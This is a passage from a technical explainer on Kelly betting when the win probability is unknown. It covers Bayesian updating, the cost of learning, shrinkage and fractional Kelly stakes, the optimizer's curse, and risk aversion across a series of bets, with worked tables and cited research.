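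With a known p, the chance that a full Kelly bettor's wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is at most x. The proof by Busseti and colleagues assumes the same bet every time, with independent results. The bound also holds for a bettor who updates, even though she changes her stake after each result and, under her own beliefs, the results aren't independent, since a win makes another win more likely.

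The reciprocal of her wealth starts at 1. After her first bet it is 1/1.10 with probability 0.55 or 1/0.90 with probability 0.45, so its average is 0.55/1.10 + 0.45/0.90 = 1. The average is also 1 for any other mean probability, by the same calculation as for a known p. The reciprocal therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall but stays at 1 on average.

Now suppose she plans to stop as soon as her wealth falls to x or below. The reciprocal of her wealth is then at least 1/x. Since its average can't exceed 1, the chance that she ever stops, multiplied by 1/x, can't exceed 1 either, so that chance is at most x. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that it becomes an equality for a large class of processes that move continuously. The bound is therefore close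 to the actual chance when stakes are small, and slightly too high when wealth can jump past x in one bet.

Under her own prior, the bettor's risk therefore has the same limit as if she knew p. This holds only if she updates her probability as she bets, and a bettor who stays at 10% whatever happens has no such limit.

The result also holds at odds other than even money. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that the payoff of any available bet, divided by the payoff of the bet with the highest expected log payoff, has an expected value of at most 1 under the bettor's probabilities. Not betting counts as a bet with a payoff of 1, so the reciprocal of her wealth can't rise on average. The bound also holds if she can bet on only one side and doesn't bet when her mean win probability is below one half, although her wealth is then no longer the ratio of two probabilities.

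The phrase "by her own prior" matters because the chance is an average over all the values of p she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, meet the same limitation in website experiments, where a company shows visitors two versions of a page and compares the results. They track the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the versions differ divided by the probability if they don't. This is the same quantity as the bettor's wealth. A company that gives up on an experiment when the Bayes factor falls to 0.1 will wrongly give up in at most 10% of the experiments where the versions really differ, averaged over the prior for the size of the difference. The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each size.

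The average covers very different risks at different values of p. If p is exactly 0.50, the bettor's wealth eventually falls below every level, because her model can't predict a fair coin better than a constant 50% forecast does. She loses slowly because her stakes shrink as the evidence comes in. If she wins half her bets, she has 46% of her money left after 100 bets and about 5% after 10,000. For values of p just above or below 0.50, she is also nearly certain to fall to half her wealth at some point, though she eventually recovers. The chance of such a fall is well below one half only for values of p far from 0.50, and these bring the average down.

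If her prior puts too much weight on large edges, the true risk is higher than the bound. If she had started with a flat prior and no trial bets, and p was 0.55, she would have 20 cents of each starting dollar after 100 bets with 55 wins. She would break even after about 600 bets at the same win rate. Starting from Beta(22, 18), the same 55 wins leave her with 88 cents.

A worse error is a prior that rules out the truth. A bettor who is sure that p is at least 0.60 will always stake at least 20%, however many bets she loses. If p is 0.52, her growth rate at that stake is −0.012 per bet, and her wealth goes to zero. Giving some weight, however small, to every value between 0 and 1 prevents this, because the data will eventually outweigh the prior.

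### What learning costs

A bettor who knew p from the start would do better than one who has to learn it. Browne and Whitt calculated how much better by moving to continuous time, where small bets follow one another without a gap and the approximation ef − f²/2 for growth is exact. Let her distribution for the edge be normal, with mean e and standard deviation s, and let N be the length of the series in bets. Her expected log wealth, starting from zero, is

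told p at the start: N(e² + s²)/2

stays at the stake for the mean: Ne²/2

updates as she goes: N(e² + s²)/2 − ½ ln(1 + Ns²)

A bettor who knows the true probability from the start gains Ns²/2 over one who never learns it, and this gain grows in proportion to the number of bets. Having to learn the probability while betting reduces the gain by ½ ln(1 + Ns²), which grows only with the logarithm of the number of bets.

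The first formula depends on s² because growth at the Kelly stake is proportional to the square of the edge. If the edge is equally likely to be 0 or 0.20, a bettor who knows which it is has an average growth of 0.010, compared with 0.005 for an edge of exactly 0.10. The spread of p has no effect on the right stake, but it raises the growth she can expect over a long series, provided she learns about p as she bets.

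For a beta distribution equivalent to n results, s² is close to 1/n. Beta(22, 18) is equivalent to 40 results, so the cost of learning over the next N bets is about ½ ln(1 + N/40). The table gives the expected log wealth in the example, calculated for even-money bets on either side.

| Bets to come | Told p at the start | Updates | Stays at 10% | Cost of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
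| 20 | 0.347 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 1.735 | 1.109 | 0.501 | 0.626 |
| 1,000 | 17.35 | 15.72 | 5.01 | 1.63 |

After 100 bets, a difference of 0.626 in log wealth means that the informed bettor typically has √3.5 = 1.87 times as much money as the one who learns. After 1,000 bets she has √26 = 5.1 times as much. That is a large gap in dollars, but the difference in log wealth is 9% of the informed bettor's total, compared with 58% after 20 bets. If the bettor can back only one side, she can't profit when p is below one half, so perfect information is worth a little less. Her growth when she knows p falls by about a ninth.

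The shortfall from having to learn the probabilities grows logarithmically in quite general settings. Despons and colleagues find that over t races with M horses, their learning gambler's log wealth falls behind an informed gambler's by about (M − 1)/2 × ln t, whatever the odds. A race with M horses has M − 1 unknown probabilities, since the last one follows from the others, so each adds about ½ ln t to the gap. When the result of each race depends on who won the one before, there are M(M − 1) unknown probabilities, and the gap grows in proportion. A bettor who adds a factor to her model has another number to learn, so the factor helps only if it improves her predictions enough to outweigh the extra shortfall.

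Despons and colleagues also estimate how long a gambler who starts with a flat prior keeps losing money before he knows more than the bookmaker. The estimated number of bets is (M − 1)/2 divided by the informed gambler's growth rate. For a coin at even money, this gives 25 bets if p is 0.60, 100 if it is 0.55, and 2,500 if it is 0.51. If the odds match the true probabilities, the losing phase never ends. They advise a gambler who can sit out to watch for about the estimated number of bets before betting.

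That advice is consistent with Browne and Whitt's theorem, under which waiting never helps, because the theorem assumes that the bettor believes her prior. A flat prior gives a 50% chance that p is either below 0.25 or above 0.75, which hardly anyone believes about an even-money bet. Someone who did believe it would be right to bet heavily after the first win. Someone who doesn't can wait until the data have outweighed the prior, or can replace the prior, which costs less because she can then bet sensibly from the start. Despons and colleagues replace it in their improved strategy, which starts from the bookmaker's odds and loses less at the beginning. Proietti (2023), in *Learning strategies in Kelly's horse model*, simulated both versions. Starting from the odds did better when the odds were fairly close to the true probabilities, but the flat prior did better when they were far off.

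The choice of prior matters less to a bettor who wants protection against any sequence of results and doesn't assume a fixed p. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016), which uses betting strategies to design learning algorithms, estimates p with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. The rule adds half a win and half a loss to the record, so 12 wins in 20 become 12.5 in 21, or 0.595. A Bayesian with the prior Beta(½, ½) would make the same estimate. The rule shrinks the observed rate far too little for someone who expects most edges to be small.

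### Betting in order to learn

The theorem assumes that the bettor sees every result whether or not she bets, but this isn't always true. Nobody learns how often a slot machine pays out unless someone plays it, and a trader may not find out what price her orders would get until she sends some. The stake then affects what she knows later, so she can no longer maximise each term of the sum separately, and an unfavourable bet can be worth making for the information.

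Suppose the bettor's distribution is Beta(18, 22), with a mean of 0.45, and she can bet only on a win. On a single bet, her best stake is zero. But if she sees results only by betting, a stake of zero means she will never learn whether p is above one half, and there is about a 26% chance that it is. Suppose she tries 40 bets at the smallest stake allowed, 1% of her wealth. The trial lowers her expected log wealth by 0.042, or about 4% of her money. There is about a 16% chance that she wins at least 23 of the 40, which brings her mean above one half. If she does, she then stakes the Kelly amount for the new mean; otherwise she stops. Averaged over the trial's possible results, each later bet adds 0.00057 to her expected log wealth, so the trial is worthwhile if at least 75 more bets follow. With 1,000 more bets, the expected gain is more than ten times the trial's expected loss.

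If she can bet as little as she likes, the information costs almost nothing, so she should always buy it, as she did with her 20 tiny trial bets at the start.

Jacquier and Polson seem to reach a similar conclusion for an ordinary investor, but the value of information can't be the reason for their result. They report that a risk-averse investor who thinks the odds are two to one against her should still invest 11.7% of her wealth, and they attribute this to "the option value of future learning". But their investor updates her beliefs after every period, whatever she stakes, so she doesn't need to bet in order to learn.

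The figure comes from Ferguson and Gilstein, who give a different explanation and rule out this one because "we get the information about investments whether or not we invest". Their investor values money by its square root, which is power utility with a risk aversion of ½, so she is less cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. Jacquier and Polson state the formula for risk aversion above 1 and say the stakes are for ten and nine bets to go. But in Ferguson and Gilstein's table, the investor bets 97.3% with 14 bets to go, loses, and then bets 11.7% with 13 to go.

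A two-bet case shows where such stakes come from. The investor has a flat prior and can back only one side, so the first bet is exactly fair. If she wins it, her mean rises to 2/3, and she will stake 60% on the second bet, which raises her expected utility by 5.4%. If she loses, her mean falls to 1/3 and she won't bet again. A dollar is therefore more useful to her after a win than after a loss, because she can then bet with an edge. She moves some money towards the winning case by staking 5.3% on the first bet, even though it has no edge. The effect grows with more bets to come, since a p close to 1 would let her nearly double her money every time.

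Logarithmic utility removes the effect. After a win, the second bet adds the same amount to the logarithm of her wealth whether she is rich or poor, so it gives her no extra reason to want more money when she makes it. In Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, the investor with logarithmic utility stakes nothing when her mean win probability is one half or lower, and the same is true of a more cautious investor with a risk aversion of 2.

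The 5.3% stake also depends on the rule against betting on a loss. Without that rule, betting on a loss would be as attractive after losing the first bet as betting on a win is after winning it. Money would then be equally useful after either result, so the square-root investor would stake nothing on the fair first bet.

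## Theory: why point estimates lead to bets that are too large

Many bettors and investors put the observed win rate or average return into the Kelly formula without combining it with a prior. Their stakes tend to be too large, even when the estimate is right on average.

### What an error costs

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, calculate how much a wrong estimate of the win probability p reduces the growth rate for even-money bets when p is close to one half. If p = 0.5 + d, where d is the margin over the break-even probability, the edge is 2d. The small-stake formula for the growth rate is then 2df − f²/2, where f is the fraction of the bankroll staked, and the Kelly stake of 2d gives a growth rate of 2d².

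Now suppose the bettor's estimate is off by r. She sees a margin of d + r and stakes 2(d + r), and her growth rate is

4d(d + r) − 2(d + r)² = 2(d² − r²)

An error of r therefore reduces her growth by 2r², whether she overestimates or underestimates the probability. If the error is as large as the margin, she has no growth, because she stakes twice the Kelly amount after an overestimate and nothing after an underestimate.

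The win rate in n trial bets has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 1/(4n) when p is near one half. Setting the stake from that win rate instead of the true p reduces growth by about 1/(2n) per bet on average. After 20 trial bets the reduction is about 0.025, which is more than the 0.020 of growth that the best stake gives when p is 0.60. When p is 0.51, the best stake gives only 0.0002, so a bettor needs about 2,500 trial bets before betting on the estimate increases growth on average.

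These figures assume that she bets on losing whenever her estimate falls below one half. If she can only decline, she loses less, because she never backs the wrong side. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, Aldous and Bruss give her average growth in this case as

2(d² − σ²)Φ(d/σ) + 2σd φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and φ is the height of its bell curve there. The expression is positive when d is more than about 0.84σ. That works out at about 1,763 trial bets for p = 0.51 and 440 for p = 0.52, almost exactly the 1,761 and 438 that Medo and colleagues found for a bettor with a flat prior.

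With only 20 trial bets, the stakes are too large for these approximations to be accurate, so an exact sum is better. Suppose p is 0.60 and a bettor makes the 20 trial bets, then bets only on winning and stakes either the plug-in amount or half of it.

| Wins in the trial | Chance | Plug-in stake | Growth per bet | Growth per bet at half the stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer | 24.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
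| 11 | 16.0% | 10% | 0.0150 | 0.0088 |
| 12 | 18.0% | 20% | 0.0201 | 0.0150 |
| 13 | 16.6% | 30% | 0.0147 | 0.0188 |
| 14 | 12.4% | 40% | −0.0024 | 0.0201 |
| 15 | 7.5% | 50% | −0.0340 | 0.0188 |
| 16 or more | 5.1% | 60% or more | −0.085 or worse | 0.0147 or less |

Averaged over all the possible trials, the plug-in stake has a growth rate of about −0.0005, so she makes nothing from the real 20% edge she has in every row. This average leaves out the 1 in 27,000 chance of 20 wins, after which she would stake everything she has. Half the plug-in stake has an average growth rate of 0.0117.

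Her average stake is 22%, close to the Kelly stake of 20%. Her average profit depends on her average stake, so random errors hardly change it. But volatility reduces growth by f²/2, so the average reduction depends on her average squared stake. With the same edge on every bet, a bettor who stakes 10% half the time and 30% the other half loses more growth to volatility than one who always stakes 20%. Cutting every stake by a tenth reduces her average profit by a tenth and the growth lost to volatility by about a fifth. These two effects would cancel at the Kelly stake if she made no errors, but her errors increase the loss from volatility, so the cut raises her growth.

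### How far to cut the stake

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, study how much to cut the plug-in stake. For a fixed p, they average growth over all the estimates the bettor might have made, as in the table above, and look for the share k of the plug-in stake that maximizes this average.

The small-stake formula gives a good approximation to their answer. A stake of 2k(d + r) has a growth rate of 4kd(d + r) − 2k²(d + r)². If the errors average zero and have variance σ², the average growth rate is

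4kd² − 2k²(d² + σ²)

which peaks at

k = d² / (d² + σ²)

The same formula works at other odds if d is the true probability minus the price, where the price is the win probability at which the bet breaks even. A bet at two to one, for example, has a price of one third.

In the example, the observed margin is 0.10 and the error variance is 0.60 × 0.40/20 = 0.012. The factor is 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.012) = 0.45, which cuts the plug-in stake from 20% to 9.1%, close to the Bayesian bettor's 10%.

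In *Fractional Kelly*, Morse recalculated one of the paper's examples, an even-money bet with p = 0.70, without using the approximation. He found that the best bet is about half of full Kelly when the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.20, and nearly full Kelly when it is 0.05. The approximate formula gives fractions of 0.50 and 0.94. He also reports that Baker and McHale proved that some shrinking always helps, whatever the distribution of the errors, provided the bettor can back either side. If the bettor can only decline, the best fraction in the example rises from 0.45 to about 0.53, because declining already removes some of her errors.

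Baker and McHale compared several ways of estimating the factor, in a simulation and on records of tennis betting. In both, the shrunken stakes did better than the raw Kelly stakes. Baker and McHale recommend one of the estimates as a "back of envelope" correction for ordinary bettors. The tennis result is good evidence that raw stakes are too large on real bets, where nobody knows the true probabilities. It is weaker evidence for this particular factor, since halving every stake also beats raw Kelly by a wide margin in the table above. The paper also covers other risk-averse utility functions, for which the correction may enlarge the stake.

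The main difficulty with the factor is that it depends on the true margin d, which the bettor doesn't know. If she uses the observed margin instead, she is deciding how far to trust that margin by using the margin itself, which may be high because of luck. The next table shows the effect for different records, with the Bayesian stake from the Beta(10, 10) prior for comparison.

| Wins in 20 | Plug-in stake | Baker and McHale's factor | Shrunken stake | Kelly stake at the posterior mean |
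| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 10% | 0.17 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 12 | 20% | 0.45 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 14 | 40% | 0.79 | 31.7% | 20% |
| 16 | 60% | 0.92 | 55.1% | 30% |

So the close match at 12 wins is partly a coincidence. The prior is worth 20 bets and the record is 20 bets, so the Bayesian stake is always half the plug-in stake. The shrinkage factor reduces the stake a lot after a modest record and hardly at all after a spectacular one, although luck is more likely to have helped the spectacular record. After 16 wins in 20 even-money bets, it still gives a stake of 55% of wealth, which most people in that position should not bet. The factor is most useful when the estimate already rests on plenty of data, because the observed margin is then close to the true one.

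A bettor can also easily apply the factor to the wrong number. Suppose she puts her posterior mean, 0.55, and its spread, 0.078, into the formula. The factor is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.078²) = 0.29, and her stake falls from 10% to 2.9%. This corrects for the same uncertainty twice, and by her own beliefs the second correction halves her expected growth per bet, from 0.0050 to 0.0025.

### Fractional Kelly as a better estimate

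The same reasoning leads to an explanation of why fractional Kelly works for investors. In *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, Rising and Wyner (2012) set out to explain why fractional Kelly portfolios often grow faster than full Kelly ones in practice, over longer periods as well as short ones, even though staking less than Kelly lowers long-run growth in theory.

Their proof starts from the approximate Kelly stake for a single investment, which is the estimated return minus the interest rate, divided by the variance. It then replaces the estimated return with a weighted average that puts weight α on the interest rate and 1 − α on the estimate. This multiplies the difference between the return and the interest rate by 1 − α, so it multiplies the stake by 1 − α too. Half Kelly on the average past return is therefore the same as full Kelly on a return halfway between that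 average and the interest rate. This also holds for a portfolio of many investments.

This turns the choice of a Kelly fraction into a standard statistical problem, finding the blend with the smallest expected squared error. Rising and Wyner's answer for one investment is

α = error variance / (error variance + squared excess return)

where the excess return is the true return minus the interest rate. The share of Kelly to stake, 1 − α, is Baker and McHale's factor. The two agree because the growth lost to an error is proportional to the squared error, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is also the one with the most growth. Shrinking the estimate makes it too low on average, but it reduces the random error by more than enough to compensate.

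Thorp's rough figures for the American stock market were an excess return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 15%. The error variance after n years of data is therefore 0.0225/n, which equals the squared excess return, 0.0025, after nine years. An investor who relies on nine years of returns should stake half Kelly, and one with 36 years should stake four fifths of Kelly.

Rising and Wyner also ran a simulation based on the returns of S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2010. In each of 1,000 trials, they formed two portfolios from 25 randomly chosen stocks. One used shrunken average returns, with variances and correlations estimated from the sample. The other used raw average returns but the true variances and correlations. The shrunken portfolio still lost far less growth to estimation error. Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds by reducing estimation error rather than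 risk. The simulation supports the claim about growth, but dislike of large drawdowns is a separate reason to stake less.

When risk aversion and uncertainty about the return both apply, the two reductions multiply. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 stakes about half Kelly even if she knows the true return. If her data also justify only half the observed excess return, she should stake a quarter of the plug-in amount, which is 5% instead of 20% in the even-money example. This doesn't double-count, because one half comes from her risk aversion and the other from her evidence about the return.

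In practice, Rising and Wyner estimate α from the data with a simpler formula, the error variance divided by the squared observed excess return. The two formulas nearly agree when there is plenty of data, but not for the even-money bettor. The simpler formula gives 0.012/0.010 = 1.2, and since α can't exceed 1, she should bet nothing, compared with 9.1% under the other formula. Because the standard error of her win rate is larger than her observed margin, she can't determine from her record alone how much to shrink that margin. She needs information from outside the record, such as a prior.

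*Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) mentions two further estimators that lead to fractional Kelly. One minimises the average loss of growth, and the other gives portfolio weights that are right on average. The plug-in weights are too large on average, even if the estimated return is unbiased, because the formula divides by an estimated variance. Underestimating the variance raises the stake by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

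Some research tries to avoid estimation error without shrinking. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) studies a market in which the price can move to only one of two values at each step. It proves that an investor who adds a European option, a contract to buy or sell at a fixed price on a fixed date, can combine two Kelly portfolios in a way that is robust to estimation error in the long run. If she knows the probabilities, adding the option doesn't change her growth. The method requires trading an option on the same thing she is betting on, which a sports bettor usually can't do.

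### The choice of loss function

Both shrinkage formulas assume that the bettor wants the most growth. Chu, Wu and Swartz also considered bettors with other goals.

Their most flexible alternative raises the distance between the stake and the true Kelly stake to a power between 1 and 2, and adds an extra penalty when the stake is too high. The best stake is sensitive to this extra penalty. With the power at 1 and the same data, the even-money bettor's best stake falls from 10.2% with equal penalties to about 6% if an overbet counts one and a half times as much as an equally large underbet, to about 3% if it counts twice as much, and to zero if it counts three times as much, which is the penalty implied by the percentile rule.

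In the cases Chu and colleagues studied, all the modified stakes were smaller than the original Kelly stake, largely because of the prior they chose. It was centred on a 50% win rate, while the bets in their example needed 52.4% to break even. Any observed win rate high enough to justify a bet was therefore above the centre of the prior, which pulled the posterior mean below the observed rate. Chu and colleagues defend a cautious prior by noting that gamblers often overestimate p. A bettor whose prior was centred above her observed rate would stake more than the plug-in amount, because the prior would pull her estimate up.

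### Two ways of averaging

A dispute on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, concerned whether shrinkage of this kind contradicts the rule that only the mean of p matters. SimonM's post *Never Go Full Kelly* recommended multiplying every Kelly stake by 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the margin divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. This is Baker and McHale's factor in another form. Using the standard deviation of the bet's payoff by mistake would cut the example's stake from 20% to less than 1%.

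Another contributor, Abram Demski, objected that uncertainty about the model can't change the right stake for someone who values the logarithm of wealth. He argued that the bet either wins or loses, and the probability p that the bettor gives to winning already accounts for that uncertainty. At first he suspected that the post described a bettor who fixes the fraction she bets at the start and never learns. SimonM replied that he meant a series of different events, each estimated with the same uncertainty, and wrote down the average he thought each of them was using.

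SimonM's average holds the true p fixed while the estimate, and therefore the stake, varies. In the average he attributed to Demski, the chance of winning equals the estimate each time. Both calculations are correct, but the best fraction of the Kelly stake is less than 1 in SimonM's and exactly 1 in Demski's. Demski called SimonM's a "God's-eye view" because it evaluates a rule's performance given a true p that the bettor can't see.

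Aldous and Bruss distinguish unbiased estimates from calibrated ones, which helps to decide which average applies. Estimates are unbiased if they average 60% on bets whose true probability is 60%, and calibrated if 60% of the bets estimated at 60% win. These properties correspond to two different regression lines, one predicting the estimate from the true probability and the other predicting the true probability from the estimate.

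The even-money example has both an unbiased estimate and a calibrated one. Suppose the bettor's prior, Beta(10, 10), correctly describes the win probabilities of the bets she comes across, and she makes 20 trial bets on each. The observed win rate is unbiased but not calibrated, because bets with 12 wins in 20 go on to win only 55% of the time. The posterior mean is calibrated, but it is biased because when the true p is 0.60 she wins 12 of the 20 on average, which gives an average posterior mean of 0.55. The table shows the share of each stake that would maximise growth if she knew which row she was in, using the small-stake formula and assuming she can back either side.

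| True p | Average observed rate | Average posterior mean | Best share of the plug-in stake | Best share of the posterior-mean stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

The best share of the plug-in stake to bet is below 1 in every row, which is Baker and McHale's theorem, while the best share of the posterior-mean stake is below 1 in some rows and above 1 in others. She can't tell which row she is in, so she needs one share for all of them. When she weights the rows by her prior, the best share is exactly 1 for the posterior-mean stake and exactly one half for the plug-in stake.

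*The Axiomatic Trader* averages growth rates over both the true edges and the estimates. Betting full Kelly on the raw estimate gives an average growth rate of (s² − τ²)/2, where s is the spread of the true edges and τ is the typical error of the estimate. Growth is negative when the error is larger than the spread. Here the two are equal, so betting on the raw estimate yields zero growth, while betting on the posterior mean yields 0.012 per bet.

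SimonM's conclusion therefore holds for an unbiased estimate. But when Demski suggested that the argument must be about uncalibrated probabilities, SimonM disagreed, writing that "Being calibrated isn't the same as being right." If the probability is calibrated, Demski is right, and the extra cut lowers growth. SimonM nearly conceded this in a footnote to the post, writing that someone who has a posterior distribution and a utility function can simply optimise, and that the rule of thumb is for people with only a vague idea of either. Demski agreed that full Kelly seems too high in some sense and rejected only this argument against it.

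Aldous and Bruss say that the two regression lines nearly coincide if the errors are small. For betting, the errors must be small compared with the spread of the true margins, which is a much stricter condition. Suppose a professional's estimates are typically wrong by two percentage points, and the true margins in the market also vary by only about two points. Even though the estimates are unbiased, a bet that looks three points better than its price is on average only one and a half points better, so the right stake is half Kelly.

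Aldous and Bruss also ask whether a bettor who knows how accurate her estimates usually are could do better by adjusting for that accuracy, and they found it difficult to improve on the raw rule. This seems to contradict the gains from shrinking in the example, likely because no single shrinkage factor suits every margin. If true margins vary widely compared with the errors in her estimates, the factor that works best on average is close to 1. To adjust well, she needs to know what kinds of bets she tends to meet as well as how accurate she is.

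A bettor can check her calibration against her own records. If only 15% of the events she rated at 20% have happened, she can say 15% the next time her method gives 20%. Demski suggests corrections of this kind, as do Aldous and Bruss. But a bettor needs about 400 past events that she rated at 60% to tell a true 55% from a claimed 60% with reasonable confidence.

### Choosing which bets to make

A good calibration record may not protect the bettor, because she doesn't bet on everything she rates. SimonM gave the example of a forecaster who says 50% about every event. If half the events happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but would be foolish to bet against people who know more. Demski answered that the forecaster's problem comes from what the other side knows, not from uncertainty about p. That seems right, so the bettor has to be calibrated on the bets she makes, at the odds she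 is offered.

A bettor gives many football teams a 60% chance of winning, and 60% of them win. The market also prices most of these teams at about 60%, so she has no reason to bet on them. She bets only on the few that the market prices at 50%. If the market's information is different from hers but equally good, those teams win about 55% of the time. Her estimates are well calibrated across all the teams, but she stakes twice as much as she should on every bet.

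*Never Go Full Kelly* deals with this by averaging the bettor's probability with the market's, weighted by how much information each contains. If she gives her own estimate weight w, the blended probability exceeds the market's by w times as much as her own estimate does, so the full Kelly stake on the blend is w times the full Kelly stake on her own estimate. When she thinks the market knows as much as she does, she stakes half Kelly. The post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on prediction markets, who said that if a forecasting model gave a presidential candidate 90% and the market gave 62%, he would put the chance at about 80%. Full Kelly would stake 74% of wealth using the model's probability and 47% using his blend. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races, also blended his model's probabilities with the public's odds, according to *KellyBench* (2026).

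This cut avoids the double counting in the posterior-mean error described earlier, as long as the bettor's own estimate doesn't already account for the odds. If her prior was centred on the market price, as in the even-money example, her estimate already blends in that price and she should not make the cut.

Her profit in such a market depends on how accurate she is compared with the people on the other side. Aldous and Bruss show this for two people who disagree about the chance of an event and bet at odds halfway between their estimates, each staking in proportion to the disagreement. If both are unbiased, each person's average gain is proportional to the other's error variance minus their own. The more accurate person therefore makes money from the other on average, whether both forecast well or badly.

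Selection also leads to overbetting when the other side has no extra information. Suppose a bettor tries 20 tiny bets on each of many coins, all of them fair, and then bets on those that won 11 times or more. About 41% of the coins pass. Their average record is 12.1 wins in 20, so her average plug-in stake is 21%, and her wealth shrinks at a rate of about 3% per bet. The record in the main example, 12 wins in 20, is typical of a fair coin chosen this way. Each coin's win rate was an unbiased estimate before she chose, but she kept only the estimates that were too high.

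The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will on average be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased. Aldous and Bruss work through the similar case of an auction in which each bidder bids their own estimate of the item's value to them. The highest bidder wins and pays that bid, so their profit is the item's actual value to them minus their estimate. The winner has usually overestimated the value and therefore loses money.

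The more strategies an investor compares, the more the best one's observed edge tends to owe to luck. *The Axiomatic Trader* recommends subtracting √(2 ln N / n) from the observed edge of the best of N strategies, each tested on n independent bets, with the edge measured in standard deviations of a single bet. For 100 strategies and 400 bets the deduction is 0.15, so at even money the best strategy must have won more than about 57.6% of its bets to justify betting on it. This is somewhat strict, since the best of 100 worthless strategies would show an edge of about 0.125 on average. The formula also limits how many strategies an investor can usefully try. If the best one shows an edge of 0.10 after 400 bets, the deduction exceeds that edge once she has tried eight.

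If she uses a posterior mean, she doesn't need a deduction, provided the prior describes the whole set of options she chose from. Given her 12 wins in 20, her beliefs about that one bet don't depend on how many other bets she looked at. But someone who has searched through 100 strategies, most of them probably worthless, needs a prior with most of its weight close to zero edge. A prior suited to a single promising idea will lead them to overbet.

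Thorp believes that people overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it. Selection can produce this pattern even if bettors are neither vain nor careless, because people who underestimate a good bet mostly don't make it, which leaves a larger share of overestimates among the bets that are made. Past returns mislead investors in the same way when they look only at funds or strategies that have done well. According to Metel, fractional Kelly is the most popular remedy for overbetting, and Thorp and Benter have used it successfully.

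Samples can also make a bet look better by leaving out rare disasters, which leads to larger stakes. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, compare the Kelly stake for a known distribution with the stake calculated from a limited number of draws from it, and find many cases in which the stake from the draws is much larger. In some of them, the stake for the known distribution is close to zero. They consider the larger stakes an advantage, arguing that bettors who follow Kelly's theory in these cases miss "golden" opportunities that are visible in the data.

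This can happen when a bet has a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a bet usually wins or loses the amount staked, with a 60% chance of winning, but one time in a thousand a disaster costs the bettor 50 times her stake. The edge is still 0.15, but anyone who stakes 2% or more of her wealth will eventually lose everything, so the Kelly stake is only about 1.5%. A trial of 20 bets has a 98% chance of containing no disaster, and if it contains none and 12 of the bets win, the plug-in stake is 20%. A bettor who stakes that much will do very well until the first disaster, which costs her ten times her wealth. The chance of a disaster within 100 bets is about 10%, which is too high to ignore even if it may be reasonable to ignore a loss she doesn't expect to see in her lifetime.

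## Theory: when the spread of the distribution changes the stake

The spread of the bettor's distribution does not affect her stake on a single bet, because her chance of winning is the distribution's mean. Her chance of winning ten bets in a row is the average of p¹⁰, which is more than the tenth power of the mean. Under her posterior, ten straight wins have a probability of 0.54%, compared with 0.25% for a coin known to win 55% of the time. Ten straight losses are three times as likely as with the known coin. Because doubt about p makes long runs of wins or losses more likely, it can change the stake when she cares about the combined result of several bets. It can also change the stake if she limits her losses or dislikes the doubt itself.

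### A series of bets on one unknown probability

Suppose the bettor has a risk aversion of 2, so she would stake 5% on a single bet. She has to choose one stake for all of the next 100 bets, perhaps because someone else will place them for her.

Let g be her risk aversion, f the stake, N the number of bets, and m and s² the mean and variance of the edge. The edge is 2p − 1, so its variance is four times the variance of p. In the example, m is 0.10 and s² is 0.0241.

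When the edge is small, the logarithm of her final wealth is roughly normal, with mean N(mf − f²/2). Its variance has two parts. Luck contributes Nf², because the luck in one bet is independent of the luck in the next. Doubt about the edge contributes N²f²s², because if p is lower than she thinks, it is lower in every bet. With power utility, she values the gamble as much as a certain sum whose logarithm is the mean minus (g − 1)/2 times the variance. This certain sum is called the certainty equivalent, and here its logarithm is

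N × [mf − ½f²(g + (g − 1)Ns²)]

which is highest at

f = m / (g + (g − 1)Ns²)

With g = 2 and N = 100, the denominator is 2 + 2.41, so the stake falls from 5% to about 2.3%. If she kept staking 5% for all 100 bets, the series would be worth the same to her as a certain loss of about 5% of her wealth, so she would do better not to bet. At 2.3%, it would be worth the same as a certain gain of about 12%.

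| Number of bets | Risk aversion 1 (logarithmic) | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Luck and doubt contribute equally to the variance after 1/s² bets, which is about 41 in the example. After 100 bets, doubt contributes 2.4 times as much as luck. With logarithmic utility, g − 1 is zero, so the variance doesn't affect the stake for any number of bets. For a handful of bets, the formula is more accurate with N − 1 in place of N, which also makes it agree with the result that the spread doesn't matter for a single bet.

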